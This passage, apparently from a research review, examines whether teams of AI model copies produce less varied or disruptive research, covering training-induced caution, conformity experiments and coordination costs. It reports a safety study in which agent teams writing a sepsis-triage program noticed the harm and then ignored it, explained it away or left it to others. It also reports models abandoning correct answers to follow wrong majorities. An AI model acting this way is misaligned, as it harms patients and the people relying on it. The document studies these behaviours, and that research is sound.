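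The 75/25 split isn't necessarily the best one, though an imperfect split is often better than none. In this simple version, one researcher on B would be enough, and the other 24 could do something else. If each approach needs many researchers, the best split depends on how much one more researcher would add to each, whereas self-interested researchers consider only the share they can expect.

If the researchers were 100 copies of one model with the same information, and each picked the approach that looked more likely to work, they would all pick A. Each choice would be sensible, but no copy would be working on B.

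Offering the copies a share of the credit would not reliably solve this. If all 100 choose A, each can expect 0.006 units, while a single copy that switched to B could expect 0.2. But if one copy notices this, the other 99 may notice it too, and then they all switch. Copies that reason alike need a way to act differently. Each could use a random-number generator to pick A with a probability of three-quarters, which would put about 75 of them on A. Or an orchestrator, an agent that divides up the work, could assign 25 copies to B. Using an orchestrator makes all 100 copies one AI team, whereas copies that choose at random can remain separate.

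The history of stomach ulcers illustrates what a laboratory could lose without such a rule. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, describe how an influential study in the 1950s seemed to rule out bacteria as the cause. Most researchers concluded that excess acid was to blame, and work on bacteria nearly stopped. A few dissenters kept pursuing the idea, and by the 1980s decisive evidence supported them. A hundred copies that had all read the 1950s study might well have all abandoned the bacterial hypothesis.

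Singer and Garzino Demo argue that AI agents should work in varied groups because the benefits of a varied research community do not depend on anything specifically human. They are right about the benefits, but variety among people comes partly from specifically human things, such as the wish for credit. A laboratory that wants the same variety from copies has to supply a substitute for them.

### What takes the place of a career

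Training could make copies cautious even without careers, so it would be useful to know whether current models avoid risky research directions. The closest study, *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026), showed eight models the goals and results of recent machine-learning papers, each with two possible next steps. The paper's own authors had recommended one step, and the other came from a similar paper. Each model saw 80 such pairs, each in both orders.

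The models consistently chose the authors' direction in 45% to 67.5% of pairs, and consistently chose the other in 15% to 36%. When models disagreed with the authors, one recurring pattern was to favor scaling up or generalizing the existing result over a new method or an application. Trehan and Chopra's work shows that models have preferences about research, but it is weak evidence that those preferences are cautious. The study did not measure risk, the two main shifts towards scaling made up only 35 of the 169 disagreements, and that count isn't adjusted for how often a scaling option was available.

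Changing the prompt had a limited effect. Trehan and Chopra tried removing the research goal, removing the instruction to act as a research assistant, rewording the task, and asking the model to predict what the authors would choose. On average, 67% to 81% of the disagreements remained, depending on the change. Most of the others became inconsistent choices, and few became agreement with the authors. None of the prompts told a model to take more risks, so the study doesn't show whether a laboratory could get bolder choices just by asking for them.

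The evidence about training is better. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), Si, Yang and colleagues built a system that turned a model's research ideas into code, ran the experiments and returned a score. In one task, the ideas had to improve the training of a small language model within 25 minutes. The researchers then used the scores to train the model that proposed the ideas, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3. An idea scored zero if its code failed to run.

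Training improved the average idea but not the best one. Before training, 51 of the 128 ideas in a batch were versions of two simple suggestions: replacing one standard method of rescaling the network's signals with another, and averaging the network's weights over several points in its training. After 68 rounds of training, 119 of 128 were. Both suggestions were easy to implement and reliably earned some reward. The model also reasoned less before proposing an idea. Si and colleagues think this was because longer reasoning led to more complicated ideas, whose code failed more often.

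This is much like a grant scheme that punishes failure. A dull idea that worked earned a higher reward than an ambitious one that crashed, and after enough rounds the model had learned to propose dull ideas, even though it had no income to protect. Si and colleagues tried showing the model its earlier results, rewarding longer reasoning and penalizing similar ideas. They saw no clear gains in the first few rounds and stopped these tests early. The experiment used one fairly small model and two tasks, so it shows that training can produce this kind of caution, but not how much of it the leading models have.

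Part of the problem is that standard training maximizes the average reward, and a laboratory looking for a breakthrough cares about the best result. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, warn that a model trained on average reward can settle on safe actions and neglect risky ones that might lead to a discovery. Their method, TTT-Discover, continues to train a model while it works on a single problem, and in place of the average reward it uses

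J = log E[e<sup>βR</sup>]

where *R* is the reward, E is the average over attempts, and β sets how heavily high rewards count. Suppose a safe idea always scores 1, and a risky one scores 3 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. By average reward, the safe idea wins easily, by 1 to 0.3. With β = 2, the safe idea gets log(e<sup>2</sup>) = 2. The risky one gets log(0.9 + 0.1 × e<sup>6</sup>), or about 3.7, and is now the better choice. When β is close to zero, the formula ranks ideas much as the average does, and when β is very large only the best possible result matters.

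With an openly available model and a few hundred dollars of computing per problem, Yuksekgonul and colleagues beat the best known results on nearly all the problems they tried in mathematics, programming and biology. Their method, TTT-Discover, also reuses promising earlier solutions, so the gains can't all be credited to the new objective. *CURIO* (2026) adds a reward for curiosity to the reward for the task. On two mathematical problems, it kept the model's programs more varied than TTT-Discover did at every stage shown, though different-looking programs can use the same strategy. On all these problems, a computer can score each attempt immediately, whereas nobody can score a new research direction until long after it has been chosen.

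Developers can also use scientists' judgments of one another's work to reward a model. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026), researchers trained one model to predict which of two papers would receive relatively more citations, then used its predictions to reward another model for its research ideas. This resembles the rewards of an academic career, but it may leave out the penalty for failure that makes people careful. The first model learns only from existing papers, so its training data include no failed projects, and risky published papers had more citations in Foster and colleagues' data. Such training could therefore favor risk more than a real career does. It could also favor fashionable topics, since citations are easier to get where many people are working.

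A third option is to reward novelty itself. *Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* (2025) describes training a model to propose ideas that differ from related published work. A model can earn that reward with an idea that is merely strange, so a laboratory would still need to test ideas for quality. Together, these experiments suggest that the developer largely decides how bold copies are, and can change this much faster than a university can change its promotion rules.

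### Which incentives grow with the team

Caution from training affects AI teams of every size alike. Other sources of caution may depend on team size, and a laboratory could create them unintentionally.

| Source of caution | Does it grow with the size of an AI team? |
|---|---|
| Training that rewards reliable results | No, because every copy has the same weights |
| An automated grader that prefers safe projects | No, unless it is stricter with larger requests |
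| An instruction to avoid wasting computing time | Only if a larger team commits more to each project |
| Managers who must answer for a failed project | Probably, because a larger failure costs more and attracts more attention |

The payroll argument mostly doesn't apply to copies of an AI researcher. A human team of fifty still has to be paid in the months after a project fails, but a laboratory can stop fifty copies and start them again when it has other work for them. If their files are saved, the copies need not lose what they have learned.

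The size of the stake would still matter for copies of an AI researcher. A thousand copies that spend all their computing time on one experiment risk a thousand times as much as one copy with a thousandth of that time. The people who approve the experiment do have careers, and they may demand better odds of success. But that pressure comes from putting everything into one project. The thousand copies could instead run 200 projects with five copies on each, so that no single failure would matter much.

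Small AI teams could even be more cautious than large ones. Suppose a laboratory divides its copies into 1,000 teams, gives each a week's computing budget, and renews the budget only for teams that have improved some score. If the copies know this and try to keep their projects going, they are in the position of researchers on a short NIH grant, and a team with a single project has no other result to show if that project fails. In one large team, the same copies could make up for a failed project with successful ones, as Wang and colleagues suggest large human teams do. A laboratory that wants small teams to take risks would have to support them more as Howard Hughes does, with enough computing time to survive an early failure and permission to change direction.

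## Pressure to agree: groups of AI agents writing research proposals

People who discuss a problem together usually produce fewer ideas than the same number of people working apart. *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 experiments that compared real groups with *nominal groups*, in which people work alone and the experimenter pools their ideas. The nominal groups did better in 18 of them. The other four, which all used groups of two, found no difference. In one experiment with groups of five, seven and nine, the gap widened as the groups grew.

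Part of this loss has nothing to do with agreement. Only one person can speak at a time, so the others have to wait, which Dennis and Williams (2008), in *Group Size Effects in Electronic Brainstorming*, call production blocking. People may also keep an odd idea to themselves for fear of what the others will think. *Electronic Brainstorming And Group Size* describes experiments in which groups of 2 to 12 students brainstormed both by talking and by typing. The larger groups had more unique ideas and more good ones when they typed than when they talked, and the difference was smaller for the smaller groups. Researchers still dispute whether large typing groups do better than people working apart, and *The Illusion of Electronic Brainstorming Productivity* argues that the evidence doesn't establish that they do.

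Neither obstacle has to exist among copies of an AI model, because they can all write at once and have no reputation to protect. But if a designer makes them speak in turn, the later copies may never form independent ideas. A person waiting to speak often has an idea already, whereas a copy typically composes its contribution only after reading everything before it.

Wu and colleagues also cite *The Cost of Collaboration* (Minson and Mueller, 2012), an experiment on how groups treat outside information. 252 people estimated nine quantities about the United States, either alone or in pairs after a discussion. They then saw other participants' estimates and could revise their own. Individuals gave the outside estimates about 32% of the weight in their final answers, and pairs about 20%. The pairs were more confident, but they would have been more accurate if they had given the outside estimates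 as much weight as individuals did. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Collaboration Can Breed Overconfidence*, pairs started out marginally more accurate than individuals but lost this lead after the revisions.

Other psychologists objected that the pairs were right to listen less. If a pair already combines two opinions, a single outside opinion deserves a third of the weight, not half, and by that standard pairs and individuals were about equally stubborn. Minson and Mueller (2013) replied that two people who talk before making an estimate no longer have two independent opinions. The pairs' first estimates were off by 40.4 percentage points on average, compared with 34.4 for the averaged estimates of two people who had worked alone. This reply is good because it rests on how accurate the pairs were. The experiment compared one person with two, so it can't show how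 a team of thirty differs from a team of three. But the dispute matters for copies because their opinions are not independent even before they talk.

### How Chen and colleagues measured variety

*Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) examines more than 10,000 research proposals on 20 topics in AI, such as reinforcement learning and causal reasoning. In a typical session, three copies of the model DeepSeek-V3 received roles, such as "first-year PhD student", and discussed a topic for four rounds. One of them then wrote a proposal with a title, a problem, a hypothesis, a method and an experimental plan. The researchers ran 50 sessions per topic for each arrangement they tested. The sessions had no contact with one another, so each counts as a separate AI team. The study measures how much the proposals differ between teams.

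Their main measure was the *Vendi score*, the effective number of distinct ideas in a set. A program turns each proposal into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and then calculates the similarity of every pair. Unrelated texts have a similarity of 0 and identical ones a similarity of 1. For *n* proposals, these similarities form a table *K* with *n* rows and *n* columns. If λ<sub>1</sub>, …, λ<sub>n</sub> are the eigenvalues of *K*/*n*, which add up to 1 and show how evenly the proposals spread over different directions, then

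Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ<sub>i</sub> log λ<sub>i</sub>)

For two proposals with similarity *s*, the eigenvalues are (1 + *s*)/2 and (1 − *s*)/2. Two unrelated proposals score 2, two identical ones score 1, and two with a similarity of 0.8 score 1.38. Five PhD students judged which of two sets of proposals was more diverse, and the score agreed with the majority 87% of the time.

The table gives the scores for five arrangements, along with ratings out of 10 by an AI judge.

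| Roles of the three agents | Vendi score | Novelty | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year PhD students | 8.08 | 6.48 | 7.88 |
| A leader and two collaborators | 6.93 | 7.08 | 8.03 |
| Mixed seniority | 6.08 | 7.92 | 8.32 |
| No distinct roles | 5.57 | 6.75 | 7.95 |
| Experts in AI, biology and medicine | 4.65 | 8.02 | 8.50 |

These scores are better for ranking the arrangements than for counting ideas. Each score covers proposals on all 20 topics, yet the highest is only about 8, so even proposals on different topics count as partly the same idea.

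The experts' proposals had the highest ratings for novelty and the lowest variety. A laboratory that judged proposals one at a time could therefore collect a thousand that each looked original without noticing that they were much alike. The ratings are also a weak guide to finished research. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that AI-generated ideas often look worse once somebody has carried them out.

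### Expertise, hierarchy and instructions

Chen and colleagues think the expert groups lacked variety because agents defer to authority. In groups with a leader, collaborators opened with phrases such as "Building on" in about 61% of sessions, and with disagreement in fewer than 1%. In one neuroscience session, the leader asked one collaborator to cover brain imaging and the other to cover its limits and ethics. Neither suggested another direction, and the final proposal was about brain imaging for disorders of memory and decision-making. By contrast, one agent in a group of "PhD students" discussing causal reasoning asked how researchers can check their assumptions when they don't know the true causes, a problem nobody had raised.

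To test whether expertise itself caused the collapse, the researchers ran groups with no leader and changed only the prompts. The prompts cast the agents as either senior or junior researchers, and either gave firm directions or invited exploration. Within single topics, the senior groups scored 3.09 for variety with firm directions and 2.95 without, and the junior groups scored 2.90 and 2.87. The senior groups were slightly more varied and the tone of the prompt made no significant difference, so expertise without hierarchy doesn't cause the collapse.

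Chen and colleagues conclude that expertise reduces variety only when combined with hierarchy. That is harder to accept, because the least varied groups, the experts from three fields, had no leader. They had the same three fields to combine whatever the topic. Their 924 proposal titles contained only 729 different words, with "multi-scale", "clinical" and "biological" among the most common, while the "PhD students" used 958 different words in 632 titles. Identical instructions could explain the experts' low variety even if no agent deferred to another.

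The results for leaders are inconsistent too. Groups with a leader had more variety than groups without distinct roles when the researchers pooled all the topics (6.93 against 5.57), but less within topics (2.29 against 3.09). Another comparison in the same paper implies a within-topic score of about 1.66 for what seems to be the same leaderless arrangement, which would mean that groups with a leader had more variety within topics too.

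Some of the agreement also came from instructions in the prompts. Collaborators were told to follow the leader's assignments and build on others' ideas, and whoever wrote the final proposal was told to use several points from the discussion. A laboratory could delete these instructions.

### Does variety fall as teams grow?

The result that seems closest to the small-team finding is that variety per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47 as groups grew from three agents to seven. The whole fall comes from dividing by a larger number. Chen and colleagues divided the Vendi score by the number of agents in a group, and the score itself rose slightly, from 3.09 to 3.32, with increases in 17 of the 20 topics. If the score had stayed at 3.09, variety per agent would have fallen slightly further, to 0.44 (3.09/7).

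This division doesn't make sense because the agents didn't each write a proposal. Each group wrote one per session, whether it had three agents or seven, so both scores describe 50 proposals. Having more agents discuss each proposal is no reason to expect the 50 to be more than twice as varied. If pressure to agree grew with the size of the group and made separate teams settle on the same safe ideas, the score should have fallen.

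Small groups still produce more proposals from the same number of copies. A laboratory with 2,100 copies gets 700 proposals if they work in threes and 300 if they work in sevens.

Even a real fall in variety per agent would not prove conformity. Suppose a model has four equally likely ideas about a topic, and each copy picks one without seeing what the others picked. Three copies will have 2.3 different ideas on average, or 0.77 per copy. Seven will have 3.5, or 0.50 per copy. To separate conformity from chance overlap, researchers would have to compare seven copies that talk to each other against seven that don't, and the test of group size didn't include such a comparison.

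A similar overlap occurs among people. *The effects of numerical and logical group size on computer-mediated idea generation* describes groups of five to ten people who shared ideas through computers. Larger groups did better, but extra members helped more when each member had different information than when everyone had all of it. Copies that have the same weights and have read the same material are an extreme case of everyone having the same information.

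Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Enhancing Research Idea Generation through Combinatorial Innovation and Multi-Agent Iterative Search Strategies*, found less variety in larger AI teams. They built teams of two to eight agents and gave each agent the background of one author of a real paper on language processing. Starting from ideas based on that paper, the agents searched the literature and proposed new ideas over three rounds, while a language model picked the best ones. Chen and Zhang counted an idea as unique if its similarity to every other idea was below 0.8. The share of unique ideas tended to fall as teams grew. The ideas' novelty compared with published papers was low at every team size and showed no trend.

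However, larger teams also produced more ideas, about 25 per round for a team of eight compared with 15 for a pair. The more ideas there are, the more likely each one is to have a near-duplicate. Even with no pressure to agree, if any two ideas had a 0.5% chance of being too similar, about 93% of ideas would be unique in a set of 15, and 89% in a set of 25. Chen and Zhang similarly attribute the fall to the model's limited knowledge. They also tested only five papers for each team size, so individual papers could have affected the trend.

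In both studies, overlap alone could explain why larger groups appeared to do worse. The studies don't rule out conformity, but they provide almost no evidence that it increases as groups grow from two agents to eight.

### Good ideas and varied ideas

Other evidence seems to favor AI teams. *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 4,541 ideas from AI teams with 341 from human teams. All the teams had three or six members, and the six tasks included both real problems, such as plastic waste, and invented ones. Five people rated every idea for novelty and usefulness without knowing where it came from, and the researchers multiplied the two ratings to get a creativity score. The AI teams averaged 0.297 and the human teams 0.151, a gap of 1.5 standard deviations that came almost entirely from novelty. The best AI idea scored 0.77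 and the best human idea 0.48.

This is compatible with the worry about variety, because the raters scored each idea by itself. If a hundred teams had proposed the same excellent idea, all hundred would have scored well. An advantage over people also doesn't show how an AI team's size affects its score. Hu and colleagues tested that separately and found no significant difference between teams of three and six. GPT-4.1 teams scored 0.280 with three members and 0.271 with six, and human teams scored 0.155 and 0.142.

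The study does show that agents can read each other's text without becoming more conventional. GPT-4.1 teams scored 0.212 when their members produced and rated ideas without discussion. They scored 0.308 in a format where they were repeatedly asked for one new idea, which was then compared with the existing ones. The increase came mainly from more novel ideas. A single GPT-4.1 agent scored 0.253. The format made little difference for o3-high, a model that reasons at length before answering.

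Chen and colleagues asked agents to build on what others had said, while GPT-4.1 did best in a format where it was asked for something new. Whether discussion narrows ideas may depend a good deal on which of these the agents are asked to do, but nobody has tested both kinds of prompt on the same task and measured both the quality of individual ideas and the variety of the whole set.

### Tests of conformity in language models

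The most direct way to measure conformity is to ask a model a question, show it other agents' answers, and see whether it changes its own. The psychologist Solomon Asch ran a similar test on people in the 1950s. His volunteers often gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line after everyone else in the group had given it.

*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) reports a test of 23 models in which several other agents unanimously gave a wrong answer. The models abandoned their own correct answer on 22.8% of multiple-choice questions and 71.0% of questions where they had to recall a fact without a list of options. Choosing a research direction is more like the second task because nobody supplies the options, but unlike both tasks, it has no known correct answer.

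Models adopted a wrong answer more often when it came from agents in their own group. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, tested 12 models against seven agents that all gave the same wrong answer. The models adopted it in 13.3% of cases when they knew nothing about the other agents, 16.7% when the agents belonged to their own group, and 7.6% when they belonged to another group. Some groups were arbitrary, such as blue and green, and others were real, such as model families. When the models knew nothing about the other agents, asking them to reason before answering reduced the rate from 13.3% to 6.7%.

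This preference for one's own group is the wrong way round for copies. If seven copies of a model agree on an answer, they may all be making the same mistake, so their agreement is worth less than that of seven different models. Yet the models in this test followed a wrong majority from another family in only 6.9% of cases, compared with 16.4% for their own family. (The increase for their own family was not statistically significant by itself, but the fall for another family was.)

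Soffer and colleagues also gave the models an ally, one agent who gave the correct answer against the majority. In Asch's experiments, a single ally reduced conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. Among the models, an ally from the same group as the majority made almost no difference. When the majority came from the model's own group, conformity was 16.4% with the ally and 16.7% without. One stubborn dissenter may be able to keep an unpopular idea alive in a human team, but one copy that disagrees may not help a team of copies as much.

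Whether pressure to agree favors small teams of AI agents depends on whether conformity grows with group size, and the evidence suggests that it soon stops growing. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found conformity in every leading model it tested, but ten other agents often had no more influence than five, and in many cases had less. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) describes discussions among 10, 20, 30 or 40 agents, most of whom had instructions to oppose a policy privately. Between 55% and 65% conformed, with no trend by group size. The agents had been prompted to share their thoughts "while fitting in", so the rate is weak evidence of how they behave without that request. Soffer and colleagues mention earlier work in which the size of the majority did matter, so size may have some effect, perhaps mostly among the first few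 agents.

### What makes copies agree

People conform partly to be accepted and partly because they think the others may know something. Copies have no social standing to lose, so the wish for acceptance should drop out unless training or a prompt imitates it. They can still treat other agents' answers as evidence. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, models conformed more under the conditions meant to capture this use of evidence than under those meant to capture social pressure. They also conformed much more when the suggested answer was close to what they would have said anyway. A team of copies might therefore move a long way from an unusual idea through a series of small, plausible changes, even if no copy would have accepted the whole change at once.

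Training may also give models a general tendency to agree, since developers reward them for being helpful and accommodating to users. Like caution learned in training, this tendency would be equally strong in AI teams of every size. But a copy can give way to another only if it sees the other's views, so a laboratory that isolates its copies prevents this, even though the tendency remains.

Reading the team's text can narrow ideas even if no agent is trying to please another. Chen and Zhang traced where the concepts in one of their ideas came from. The share from the previous version of the idea rose from 12% in the first round to 78% in the third, when only 5% came from newly found papers. A copy working alone can get stuck in the same way if it keeps rereading its own notes, so isolation removes only the influence of other copies. Starting again with an empty context would also remove the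 habit of extending an existing text.

The influence of other copies' text increases when a lone copy joins a few others, then seems to level off as the team grows. The number of copies affected by each team decision keeps growing. If every team settles on one direction, 10,000 copies in a single team will pursue one direction, while 1,000 teams of ten could pursue up to a thousand. Each copy in the large team may still be no more likely to give up an odd idea than a copy in a team of ten.

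How close it gets to a thousand depends on the copies' shared starting views, which isolation doesn't change. Chen and colleagues blame the collapse mainly on how the agents interact, but their own results suggest that these starting views also matter a great deal. When they replaced two of the three DeepSeek-V3 agents in each group with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 and kept the same roles, the expert groups' score rose from 2.20 to 2.94 in a test on five topics, and the "PhD student" groups' score rose from 2.76 to 3.40 in a test on all 20. Some of the gain may have come from GPT-4o and Claude each being more varied than DeepSeek-V3. But if interaction alone had caused the sameness, changing the models should have made little difference.

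Chen and colleagues tried a method that psychologists recommend for human groups, in which everybody writes down ideas before the discussion starts. It increased variety early in the discussion, but the final proposals of different teams were *less* varied than when agents spoke in turn and saw everything. For senior researchers, the scores were 2.67 with separate writing and 3.13 with speaking in turn. For "PhD students" there was almost no difference. One possible explanation is that when agents speak in turn, whatever the first one happens to write influences the rest, so different teams end up with different proposals. When three copies write separately, their notes mostly overlap on the ideas the model produces most often, and the team may choose those for its final proposal.

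Copies therefore still face pressure to agree, but it depends more on whether they talk to one another than on the size of their team. The harm to a laboratory depends on how many copies follow each decision. A laboratory could reduce that harm by having many separate teams choose their directions before they see one another's plans.

Keeping the copies apart permanently would have drawbacks. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, measures that helped models resist wrong answers from their peers also made them less willing to accept correct ones. Chen and Zhang's single agent produced more varied but worse ideas than their teams did. Keeping copies apart is most useful while they are deciding what to try. Once they have results to check, it is more useful to let them confer.

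## Coordination cost: what happens when AI agents are added to a task

Conferring takes time, and larger teams have more of it to do. A team of *n* members contains

n(n − 1)/2

pairs, which is 45 for ten people and 4,950 for a hundred. Nobody in a team of a hundred can keep up with what everyone else is doing. Somebody therefore divides the work in advance, gives each member a part, and joins the parts up at the end.

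That explains why large teams work to a plan, but not why they would do less disruptive research, unless planned research also tends to be developmental. Planned research might tend that way because people can plan only the tasks they can foresee, and a finding that changes the question makes the rest of the plan useless. The strongly developmental Bose–Einstein paper, for example, had a clear goal in advance. But a plan can also have a bold goal, as Capecchi's grant application did.

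Research on grants gives some support to the idea that following a plan makes work less disruptive. Small teams with government grants, which are usually for a particular project, appeared to develop existing ideas, while Howard Hughes investigators, who were free to change projects, moved into newer topics. Neither result separates the effect of a plan from the effects of cautious reviewers or generous budgets. Coordination cost could therefore rise steeply with team size, among both people and copies, and still have little to do with disruption.

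### Five ways to organize AI agents

Researchers at Google and MIT have measured what coordination costs AI agents. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared five arrangements:

- Single: one agent does the whole task.
- Independent: several agents work without contact, and an aggregator joins their answers together without comparing them.
- Centralized: an orchestrator assigns parts of the task and checks what comes back.
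- Decentralized: all the agents debate with one another until they reach a consensus.
- Hybrid: an orchestrator directs the agents, who can also send each other some messages.

The researchers tested every arrangement with nine models on four sets of tasks and with eight models on two more, for a total of 260 configurations. All of them had the same tools, prompts and total token budget, which averaged 4,800 tokens per attempt. The agents in a team had to share the number of tokens that a single agent could use alone. Otherwise, a team might have outperformed a single agent simply by doing more thinking.

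The table shows how the best and worst kinds of team compared with a single agent, averaged over models.

| Tasks | Single agent's score | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding information on the web | 0.318 | +9.2% | −35% |
| System administration and similar work | 0.344 | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Financial analysis | 0.349 | +80.8% | +57% |
| Fixing software | 0.522 | −2.1% | −14.9% |
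| Planning in the game Minecraft | 0.568 | −39.1% | −70.0% |
| Office tasks | 0.629 | +5.6% | −11% |

Financial analysis suited teams because one agent could study regulatory news while others read company filings or looked at operations. The Minecraft tasks were short sequences of steps. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the blocks and crafted the wall. A centralized team assigned the recipe to one agent, had a second agent check an inventory that every agent could already see, and left the crafting to a third. Across all tasks and team types, the average effect of using a team was −0.3%.

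Kim and colleagues estimate that adding agents starts to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of a set of tasks. Above that point, a team has less room to improve on the single agent, while its messages add as much overhead as before. The table broadly fits this rule, except for office tasks. But the exact threshold is uncertain because it is the ratio of two estimated effects. One is not clearly different from zero, and the other is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the fact that all 260 results come from only six sets of tasks.

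The study also reports that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate, from the agents' transcripts, how much extra work errors caused, not how many more wrong answers the agents gave. On average, a single agent failed at 53% of tasks, a centralized team at 54% and independent agents at 63%.

The poor result for independent agents may not count against splitting 10,000 copies into many small teams, because the aggregator in this study did not search for the best answer. A laboratory would test what its teams produced and keep what worked. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) made a fairer comparison, between a model trained to work in teams of up to nine copies and eight separate copies with a selector that chose among their answers. Average scores across 12 benchmarks were similar.

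Kim and colleagues also built a statistical model to predict how well an arrangement of agents would perform. It explains about 37% of the variation in results that were not used to fit it (R² = 0.373). A much simpler version, which uses only the AI model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explains 36%, so the detailed measures of coordination add very little. The full model was more useful for choosing between arrangements, and picked the best one in 87% of new cases.

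In every task, the agents have to reach a known goal, so none of the tasks is open-ended research. The tasks are also very short. A budget of 4,800 tokens is about 1% of what Chan and colleagues count as one researcher's working day, and a few messages between three or four agents can use up much of it. The study probably overstates how much coordination would hinder a project that lasts for days.

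### How quickly the cost grows

If every agent had to deal with every other, coordination work would grow about as fast as the number of pairs. Kim and colleagues found something close to this, with the total number of turns rising roughly as team size to the power of 1.7. But they fitted this curve to averages for their five arrangements, which differed in much more than size. With three agents, independent teams took about 11 turns and decentralized teams about 26, so how a team communicates matters at least as much as its size.

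Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, compare teams of agents with networks of computers. They begin with Frederick Brooks's rule that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Even without any messages, the order in which steps have to happen limits what extra workers can do. Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing, gives the limit. If a share *p* of the work can run in parallel, *n* workers can speed it up by at most

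1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

When 90% of the work can run in parallel, five agents can be at most 3.6 times as fast as one, and 10,000 agents at most 10 times as fast.

The researchers gave teams of one to five copies of the same model programming jobs of 20 subtasks each. In some jobs nearly all the subtasks were independent, and in others most of them depended on one another. When the researchers assigned the subtasks in advance, the median team worked 1.36 times as fast as a single agent. When the agents had to divide the subtasks among themselves, the median team worked only 0.88 times as fast as a single agent. The self-organized teams also failed a median of 19 tests along the way, compared with 4 for the teams with assigned subtasks. Agents in the self-organized teams overwrote each other's files and started on subtasks before their teammates had finished the work those subtasks relied on.

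Identical weights did not prevent any of this, because the agents had separate contexts and acted at the same time. The experiment also shows why a large team of copies might work from a plan, as large human teams do. It somewhat overstates the benefit of planning, since the researchers had already worked out the subtasks and who would do them. One clear advantage of self-organization was that faster agents could pick up work that a slow one would have delayed.

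Larger teams can keep their costs down by limiting who talks to whom. Zarov and colleagues compare two simple models. If each link between two agents takes up a share *c* of both agents' time, the share of the team's time that goes on coordination is

c(n − 1) if everyone talks to everyone

2c(n − 1)/n if each agent reports to one other, in a tree

In their teams, coordination took 12% of working time with two agents and 30% with nine. Starting from 12%, the first formula predicts 96% for nine agents and the second predicts 21%, so the real teams behaved much more like a tree. In the tree formula, the share never exceeds 2*c* at any team size. The data stop at nine agents, so they can't establish that this limit would hold for a team of 10,000. The comparison still shows that the number of pairs in a team is a poor guide to the time spent coordinating if most pairs never need to speak.

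A tree is a hierarchy, which could discourage disruptive work for other reasons. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) had agents work without a hierarchy or an orchestrator. The agents had six hours to rebuild large existing programs from scratch. Each agent announced which piece it would work on, tested the result and merged it into the shared code. On the five hardest programs in the benchmark, the average share of tests passed rose from 19.3% with one agent to 20.7% with eight, 26.5% with 32 and 28.8% with 128. On one of these programs, the document converter pandoc, 128 agents reached 50.9% and 1,024 reached 55.1%.

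These returns diminish steeply, since 128 agents can use far more computing power than one but passed only about 1.5 times as many tests. Still, messages didn't overwhelm a team of 1,024 agents, even though it contained more than half a million pairs. The agents also had an unusually clear goal, because the program they were rebuilding already existed.

### What a divided plan leaves out

It is harder to test whether plans make copies less original. The most relevant evidence comes from a safety study, *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026). It concerns *diffusion of responsibility*, in which people are less likely to act on a problem when others could deal with it. Psychologists have studied this effect in bystanders to emergencies since the 1960s.

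One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Meeting both goals was impossible with the data provided, so the agents had to choose which to favor. In one condition, a single agent did the whole job. In the other, a manager divided it among eight coders, all running on the same model.

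Programs from teams of Claude Mythos Preview caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than programs from a single copy. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and five points or less for two weaker models. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program or notice the harm it would do. When they did notice, they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to someone else. Averaged over the models, the gap was 24 points, and these differences in behavior statistically accounted for 84% of it. Most of that came from whether any agent tried to fix the problem, and much less from whether one had noticed it.

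Two things weaken this result. The AI model that labeled the agents' behavior had access to each program's outcome, although it had to support its labels with quotations. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the same behaviors explained the gap much less clearly.

An unexpected result in research is often like a fault in somebody else's part of the program. A copy assigned to run one experiment may see something strange, finish the experiment as instructed and report only the number it was asked for. If copies do this, dividing a project among them according to a plan would make them worse at making unplanned discoveries. The sepsis study doesn't test this directly, and because it compared one agent with nine, it also can't show whether the problem gets worse in larger teams.

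The cause seems to be how agents follow instructions. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that staying within an assigned part is usually sensible, since an agent that exceeds its instructions can do damage. Group chats and mutual review didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down what safety required. A laboratory could similarly make one copy responsible for following up strange results, though nobody has shown that this works for research.

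Some plans may instead make a team more adventurous. A plan can divide one solution into parts, as the manager did in the sepsis task, or it can send members in different directions. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) tested the second kind of plan on agents that were trying to speed up small programs for AI chips. In all seven comparisons, agents that shared their findings and had different research roles wrote programs that were 1.9% to 27.5% faster than those of agents that explored independently. They also beat agents that shared findings without different roles. According to the paper, agents that share everything may settle on one approach too early.

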